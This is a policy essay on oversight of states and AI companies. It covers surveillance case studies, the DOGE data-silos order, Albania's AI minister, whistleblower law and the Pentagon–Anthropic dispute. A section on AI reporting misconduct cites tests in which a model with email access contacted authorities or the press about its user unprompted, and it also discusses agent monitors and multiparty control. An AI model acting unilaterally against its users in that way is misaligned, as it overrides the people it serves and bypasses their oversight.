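Even the gains in downward oversight may not last if those being monitored can win over the monitors. A discussant's 2026 slides, published by ABFER, an Asian network of finance and economics researchers, describe a newer paper on pollution control in China. The paper traces a chain from a reform, through procurement, to collusion with monitors and under-reporting.

### Six systems under different governments

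Evidence on oversight of powerful actors comes more from case studies than from experiments. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems using public documents, audits, leaks and journalists' investigations.

| System | Place | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate readers | United States | Tracking cars for police, businesses and residents' associations |
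| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identifying suspects in the street |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting possible welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Identifying suspected militants as military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Combining police and other data to flag supposed security threats |
| Sfera | Moscow | Taking metro payments by face recognition |

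They examined ten aspects of each system: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, links to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and what became of it. They looked for features that helped governments coerce people, escape accountability, control information, repress people in advance or exclude particular groups. They also looked for safeguards that existed only on paper.

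Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ a lot between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. The systems did not need very advanced AI. IJOP collects biometric, medical, location and communications data about Uyghurs, but investigators found that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom officials detained.

In the study, a system is centralised if executive authorities control it and it draws on many sources of data. IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six systems. Sania and colleagues argue that such systems are prone to "oversight capture", because fewer institutions can veto or limit them. A 2022 Russian law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement from its restrictions. By 2022, according to reports cited in the study, police had used Sfera to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests.

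But the two most centralised systems are also the only two in autocracies, China and Russia. With six cases, the study cannot show whether oversight failed because the data were centralised or because these countries had little independent oversight to begin with. Sania and colleagues also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, and left features that might prevent such practices for later work. The study is therefore better evidence of how oversight of a centralised system can fail than of how often it fails.

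It also gives a good reason not to treat scattered data as a safeguard. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities, and private customers own the data their cameras collect. Informal sharing between those customers and the police has given federal agencies a way around state restrictions. When someone misuses the network, the company, the police and the camera's owner can each blame the others, whereas a legislature that wanted to regulate IJOP would at least know which agency to summon.

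### The US order against information silos

The United States has courts, a free press and a long tradition of keeping government records separate, so it is a better test of what happens when a democracy pools its data. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by renaming a technology unit inside the Executive Office of the President. He told agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. DOGE staff soon sought access to payment, personnel and benefit records across the government, while helping to cancel contracts and cut jobs.

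On 20 March Trump went further with an order against "information silos". The stated purpose of the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) is to reduce duplication and make overpayments and fraud easier to detect. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), agency heads had to open their unclassified records to designated federal officials and let agencies share and combine them. They also had to seek "unfettered access", as far as the law allowed, to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by third parties, according to Akin Gump's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025).

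The government's case for pooling data is strong on fraud. Someone can claim the same benefit in two states if neither state can see the other's files, and a dead person's pension can keep arriving if the paying agency never sees the death record. The Treasury reported in January 2025 that it had prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments during the first five months of a pilot that gave it Social Security's full death records. Nextgov's opinion piece *Ending data silos* (2025) describes silos as a long-standing obstacle to transparency and accountability.

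Critics reply that separate databases protect people. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, argues that the order goes against good data-security practice and helps the administration pursue deportations at the expense of privacy. A combined database is more valuable to thieves, and officials can use it for purposes people weren't told about when they gave their details. Combining records could also make the data worse, because immigrants who expect their tax or health records to reach the deportation authorities may stop filing taxes or going to the doctor.

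The Treasury pilot suggests that the two sides are not always in conflict. Congress had granted temporary access to the death records to prevent improper payments, so investigators could match the records they needed without a right to search everything.

Trump's order excludes the Executive Office of the President, where DOGE was, from its definition of "agency". For upward oversight, this is the most revealing part of the order. It lets officials chosen by the president or agency heads see more of what departments do, but gives Congress, auditors and the public no new view of the president's office. In narrow corridor terms, the order increases the state's power but not society's.

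Outsiders caught some of DOGE's mistakes. In February 2025 DOGE published a list of savings that included $8 billion from one cancelled immigration contract. Journalists checked the government's public contract records and found that the contract was worth $8 million. They could do this because the law already required agencies to publish their contracts.

### Inspectors general and the courts

Inspectors general were the people best placed to use pooled data to oversee the government itself. They are watchdogs inside federal agencies who have a legal right to agency records and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They already knew how to use such data. In 2023 a committee of inspectors general that oversaw pandemic spending matched loan applications with Social Security records and found 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers that applicants had used to obtain $5.4 billion.

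Outsiders can see, understand and judge a government's unlawful act without undoing it. On 24 January 2025, four days after creating DOGE, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons, and Trump did neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give the required notice and then dismiss them again.

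Courts had more influence over access to data, at least at first. In February 2025 a federal court in New York blocked DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems, but later let some of them in after training and vetting. On 20 March, the same day as the order on silos, a judge in Maryland temporarily barred DOGE from Social Security records that identified people. She later issued an injunction that still allowed access to anonymised data and, under conditions, to particular records that staff could show they needed.

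The Supreme Court suspended that injunction on 6 June, so DOGE staff could use the records while the case continued. On the same day, it paused an order for DOGE to hand over information in a case brought by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. The group wanted DOGE's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government argued that DOGE was exempt because it only advised the president. The trial judge had allowed the group to collect documents and testimony to test this claim, but the Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow what it could collect. Neither order decided the final outcome, but in the meantime they gave DOGE access to more of the public's records and delayed the release of information about DOGE.

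In November 2025 the director of the government's personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, but the order on silos does not depend on DOGE because it applies to agency heads. A later president could revoke the order with a signature, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill that Representative Houchin introduced in December 2025, would make it law. The dismissed inspectors general have no comparable way to return to their posts. A new data-sharing system can therefore outlast the people who built it, while the office meant to oversee them can lose its most experienced staff in an evening.

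### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member in charge of public procurement. According to Tirana Times (2025), Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" and said that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation. Livermore thought this avatar might be defensible in a country with corrupt procurement. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so a person remained answerable for it, but that person was the head of government.

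Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot for public services, developed by the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs much of the state's digital infrastructure. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, according to *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (Tirana Times, 2025).

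Prosecutors allege that AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). On 26 August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, Tirana Times (2026) reported.

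The case shows why an incorruptible evaluator would not be enough to prevent corruption, though it is not evidence that Diella is corrupt or that AI cannot reduce corruption in procurement. Whoever controls the agency that runs the software could change its instructions, choose what data it gets or write a tender that only one company can win. If the allegations are true, the kidnapping also removed a safeguard that no software could replace, a losing bidder willing to complain. Prosecutors outside the prime minister's control exposed the alleged scheme.

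Diella does not seem to have taken over procurement yet. IntelliNews found that the government had promised auditable decisions but had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. In autumn 2026, officials still described AI in procurement as a plan, and accounts of the timetable differ. An Abc News headline of 7 October, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*, reports the economy minister's promise of a start within the autumn. An undated account from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the goal as autumn of the following year.

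Diella answers citizens' requests for documents. In a November video message, it also presented a reform to centralise government purchasing, according to JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Centralised purchasing would give auditors fewer offices to inspect, but each office would be more valuable to anyone who wanted to rig a tender. Albania has agreed to six months of technical help from a UN agency to strengthen the central purchasing body.

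### Logs, purpose limits and audits

Governments that pool data usually promise safeguards, and one of the most common is a log of who searched for what and why. Police who search Flock's plate data have to enter a reason, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found these reasons were often too vague for a useful audit. If an officer types "investigation", an auditor can't tell whether the officer was investigating a murder or looking for a former partner.

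A log becomes much more useful when auditors can check a random sample of it against a separate record, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts. For example, police might have to enter a case number, which auditors could compare with the case files. This check fails if the officer can open a false case, or if the auditors answer to the police chief.

Logs also can't track data after they leave the system. In January 2026 the US Justice Department corrected what it had told the court in the Social Security case. It said DOGE staff had shared data through an outside company's server that the Social Security Administration had not approved for that use, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had shared. The correction came about ten months after the sharing, in a lawsuit that outsiders had brought.

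Purpose limits are meant to restrict data to the use for which an agency collected them. Moscow introduced Sfera to make metro payments quicker, but the police used it against protesters, and the exemption in Russian law left little to prevent this. American law is stricter. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share personal records. Since 1988, agencies that match databases to check benefits have generally needed a written agreement, and have had to verify a match and notify the person before stopping their benefits. However, the Act exempts "routine uses", which agencies define themselves.

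The limits had a partial effect when states sued over the use of Medicaid health-insurance data to find immigrants. In August 2025 a federal judge in California barred immigration authorities from using those states' data. In December the same judge allowed the authorities to use basic details such as addresses, but continued to protect medical information. The states had money, lawyers and evidence of what the government was doing with the data, all of which a single patient would probably have lacked.

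Human review is even weaker if reviewers have no time or no reason to disagree. Israel's military says analysts check whether Lavender's targets meet the legal criteria. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, even though the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

Independent audit had the best result among the six systems, but only in one of them. Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck to find welfare fraud and tested it before a full launch. The developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch or had non-Western nationalities, and the city dropped it after a pilot showed that it did worse than the existing process. In Britain, auditors from the University of Essex also found problems with facial recognition, including the wide discretion police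 had in using it. Britain had recommendations for the technology rather than a binding law, and the police have continued to expand its use.

Sania and colleagues suggest that governments set minimum standards before a pilot begins, so that officials can point to a failed test when they want to cancel. Amsterdam could also cancel easily because its caseworkers still had the old process. A government that has already merged its databases and closed the separate ones would find it much harder to act on an audit that found problems.

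## Whether insiders can raise the alarm and penalties still bite

Amsterdam chose to test its fraud software and acted on the results. But when a centre wants to keep a problem secret, outsiders may learn of it only if an insider speaks. Even then, the misconduct continues unless someone can penalise it.

### How corporate fraud comes to light

Employees expose a good deal that professional monitors miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies became public between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 7%.

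Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities.

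The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how likely an insider who knows of a fraud is to report it. Accounting fraud also breaks a clear law and leaves documents, whereas a researcher who thinks a company is testing a dangerous model carelessly may have no broken law or document to point to.

### How many people have to know

Let s be the chance that any one insider reports some misconduct, and n the number of insiders who know about it. Each stays silent with probability 1 − s. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one speaks is

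1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

The earlier figures of 87% for a hundred people and 10% for five come from this formula with s set to 2%, an illustrative value and not an estimate.

| People who know | s = 0.5% | s = 2% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 41% |

Good legal protection could make up for some loss of staff by raising s, the chance that each person speaks. Twenty people who each have a 10% chance of speaking are about as likely to produce a report as a hundred people at 2%. But with only five people, s would have to be about 33%, which seems a lot to expect of any law.

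Real insiders don't decide independently of one another. Suppose that in half of all companies each insider has a 4% chance of reporting, and in the other half nobody ever reports. The average chance is still 2%, but a hundred insiders now produce a report only 49% of the time. The figure for five insiders barely changes, at 9%. So if insiders tend to speak or stay silent together, large workforces were never as good a safeguard as the formula suggests, and automation removes less protection than it seems to.

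### Three dismissals at OpenAI

One dismissal can lower s for everyone who hears about it. On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI suspected the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, of passing secrets to an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI gave its account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details in public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspected leak of model designs through the messaging app Signal. According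 to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

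Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company does have reason to guard its model designs, and the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that might have cleared the researchers or proved the case against them. But whoever is right, if colleagues lose their jobs after talking to outside safety experts and nobody explains exactly what they did wrong, a cautious employee will avoid even the conversations that the rules allow. The three wrote that they feared this effect. If it cut s from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report from a hundred insiders would fall from 87% to 39%.

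Speaking up inside the company had not worked well either. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a 29 October letter to OpenAI from twenty House Democrats, who cited The New York Times and complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an August letter.

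The lawmakers asked OpenAI's chief executive to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. As members of the minority party, they could not compel him to reply.

An insider can sometimes do more by resigning than by staying. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears of out-of-control AI. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, writes that the resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill then under negotiation. But people who resign can describe only what happened before they left, because they lose their access to new information.

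### What the law protects

Most whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this leaves American AI workers exposed. Federal employees can safely report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but no general federal law gives private employees the same protection. Among the states, only New York goes much beyond reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for a new law, but a 2024 case illustrates the gap they describe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down because of press coverage rather than a court.

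California has gone furthest with SB 53, which protects every employee of a large AI developer who reports a breach of that law. Only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary of this smaller group ambiguous, so an engineer may not know whether they belong to it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

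Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

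These are mostly accidents and crimes involving AI, so they cover abuse of power poorly. An engineer who learned that executives had trained a model to give regulators slanted advice would probably have nothing to report under this definition. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53* notes that the definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* objects that atomic bomb tests in Nevada killed people and were also lawful federal activity.

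The provision also covers only warnings given to specific recipients. The text published by FindLaw lists the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's own superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate. It does not include journalists or independent evaluators, so a researcher who took a warning to METR could not rely on this provision.

Developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They have to give each person who uses it a monthly update and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). The channel is useful in a department of several hundred, but the managers of a team of five could probably guess who wrote a report.

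| | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Employees, with wider protection for some safety staff | Breaches of SB 53, or a catastrophic risk |
| Federal proposals | Employees, and contractors in one version | A "substantial and specific" danger to health, safety or national security, or a broken law |
| European Union | Employees, contractors and suppliers with contracts under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act |

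The federal proposals would come closer to covering cases like OpenAI's. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The measure would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the draft could weaken California's protections before Congress has replaced them.

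Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. People who use the European Commission's reporting tool should hear what it has done about their report within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The protection covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be late in applying the rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The whistleblower organisation AIWI points out that this protection applies only to people whose contracts fall under EU law. This is the larger gap, because an engineer in San Francisco can send the Commission a report but cannot rely on EU law if they are fired for it.

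### Could AI systems report misconduct?

If AI replaces most of the people who might have reported wrongdoing, perhaps the AI could report it instead. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes test scenarios in which a model with access to email and instructions to take initiative contacted the authorities or the press about what looked like serious wrongdoing by its user. Nobody had asked the model to do so, and Anthropic presented the behaviour as a reason for caution.

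OpenAI has since built monitors for its own agents. In a replay of the Hugging Face hack, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin. That is a big improvement on what happened in July. But the replay tested the monitors on an incident OpenAI already knew about. The monitors also watch AI agents for the company, and do nothing about an executive who gives those agents an improper order.

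A model that could report to outsiders would have some advantages over a person, since it has no income to lose and might read every document in the company. Its main weakness is that the insider formula assumes people decide separately, and copies of a model don't. A thousand copies have the same training, so if one would keep quiet about a certain kind of misconduct, the rest probably would too, which makes them closer to one insider than to a thousand. The centre can also choose a model that never reports anything.

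False reports are another difficulty. Suppose AI workers complete a million tasks a day, of which ten involve serious misconduct. If the models report all ten but also one in every thousand honest tasks, a regulator would receive about 1,010 reports a day, and 99% of them would be wrong. Human reports are fewer and carry more weight, partly because people rarely risk their careers over a vague suspicion. And if a model reports whatever looks criminal, a rival could plant forged evidence for it to find.

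A more modest arrangement would avoid some of these problems. The AI could record suspicious instructions in a log that an outside body holds and the centre cannot alter. A person at that body could then decide what to investigate. Customers might accept this more readily than an AI that emails the police. The arrangement would still depend on a law requiring the centre to maintain the log.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

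Once outsiders know what a centre has done, someone has to be strong enough to penalise it. A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic is probably the best recent test of how strong a state is against a leading AI company, though the state was not punishing misconduct.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work. The Pentagon made two such designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

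In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

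The case shows that a state can impose a serious consequence on one of the world's most capable AI companies before any court has ruled. That counts against the fear that such companies are already beyond a government's reach. But the government was defending its own freedom to use the models as it liked. It might be much less willing to penalise a company that had harmed the public while serving the government well.

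From the public's point of view, Anthropic was acting as a check on the state, a supplier refusing to take part much as an official might refuse an order. The designation penalises such refusals, and other AI companies will have noticed. Officials who want a model for mass surveillance need only one capable supplier to agree.

The courts' power over the state looks weaker. Judges heard Anthropic's case in public, and one court ruled against the government on constitutional grounds, which is more than a company could expect in many countries. But a government with several overlapping powers can lose a case and keep most of what it wanted, and here it needed only one of its two designations to survive. If each court had an even chance of striking down the designation before it, and the decisions were independent, Anthropic would have had a one in four chance of escaping both.

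The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that updates its models, not just Anthropic. Updates let a developer influence its models, so on this argument a government can never fully trust a model it does not control. The Pentagon has run into the problem Buterin described, that customers can use a model without controlling it. A state could solve this by taking control of the developer.

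### What the EU can do and has done

The European Commission's AI Office has had formal powers since 2 August 2026 to investigate developers of general-purpose models and enforce their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

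For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the largest possible fine is €1.8 billion. If overseers detect and understand four breaches in ten, and half of those lead to the maximum fine, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × €1.8 billion, or €360 million (0.6% of a year's turnover). By the deterrence condition, a breach worth more than that would still be profitable. The power to remove a model from the market is a much stronger threat if the company earns, say, a fifth of its revenue in Europe. But removing the model would also hurt the European businesses that rely on it, which makes the power harder to use.

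The Office says that "technical compliance dialogues" are its first choice for assessing developers' compliance, and that they may intensify now that it has formal powers. It does not appear to have fined a developer under the Act yet. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of fines is little evidence of whether it will impose them. The EU does fine companies of this size under older laws. In July 2026 it fined Google $1 billion for breaking antitrust rules, according to a video published with *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

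Recent changes to the Act centralise enforcement of the general-purpose AI rules in the AI Office, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* explains. One specialised office can build more expertise than 27 national ones. But companies then have only one office to lobby, and if it hesitates, no national regulator can bring the case instead.

### When the state takes over the company

A government that considers an AI company too dangerous or too unreliable might seize it, or take control more quietly by buying shares. In June 2026 a Senate committee sought limits on the Pentagon's direct stakes in private companies, along with an oversight board and regular briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

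Automation makes either route easier. Suppose a company needs a thousand engineers to run and improve its models, and half of them resign when the government takes over. The government has the buildings and the chips, but too few engineers to run the company properly. If AI does most of the work and the company needs only twenty engineers, the government can probably replace the ten who leave. The AI systems will keep working unless their developers have trained them to refuse.

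The takeover would remove one centre and strengthen another, because the government would add the company's models and computing power to its own tax records, police and army. The government would also lose its independence as an overseer. The regulator would be investigating its own government's project, and the government's leader may be able to dismiss the regulator, as Trump dismissed the inspectors general. Before the takeover, the company could sue the government and the government could fine the company, but neither would happen afterwards.

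Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat people, the state, companies and some advanced AI systems as four actors, and want institutions that let each check the others, as the branches of a government do. On that view, if the state and a company merge, they no longer check each other, and people face the two together. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that their design presupposes a liberal democracy, which a takeover of this kind might put at risk.

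Seizure may still sometimes be the better choice. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and there may be no time for a lawsuit if a company is close to building a dangerous system. The main issue then is whether there are conditions on how the government can use the company's capabilities.

### Approval by several parties

One possible condition is that no party can use the system alone for certain purposes. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, which would require several signatures for a very large training job. The same rule could cover other decisions, such as changing the model's basic instructions, giving it to the police or deleting its logs.

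Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but also makes it more likely that a legitimate request will be blocked. Suppose a leader who wants to misuse the system has a 30% chance of winning over any one signatory, and each signatory has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request. If the signatories decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Chance that misuse gets approval | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
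|---|---|---|
| All three of three | 2.7% | 27% |
| Two of three | 22% | 2.8% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 8.1% |

Requiring all three signatories to approve gives good protection, but it blocks more than a quarter of legitimate requests, and a government in a hurry would soon look for a way around it. Requiring approval from four of five is almost as safe and blocks far fewer legitimate requests. So it helps to have more signatories than the number who must approve.

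The benefit depends heavily on the panel members' independence. If the president can instruct three of the five, a president who wants to misuse the system needs to win over only one of the other two, and would succeed 51% of the time. If there is a 30% chance of such a president, the panel approves misuse about 15% of the time instead of 3%. A panel drawn from a court, the opposition in the legislature, an auditor and a foreign partner would be harder to control than one drawn from five federal agencies.

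Signatories also have to understand what they are signing. The council in the Apex AI story failed because most of its members relied on Apex's own systems for advice. A government that physically holds the chips may be able to replace the software that checks the signatures. That would take time and expert help, which gives others a chance to notice, but this kind of lock is more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it.

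AI companies currently approve most of their decisions themselves. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Democrats asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place. Without that oversight, OpenAI could end the pause on its own.

Having several signatories would also bring back some of the insiders that automation removes. If five independent bodies each assigned ten people to review requests, fifty people not paid by the centre would know what it was asking to do. With s at 2%, the chance that at least one of them would report an abuse is about 64%, compared with 10% for five people inside the company.
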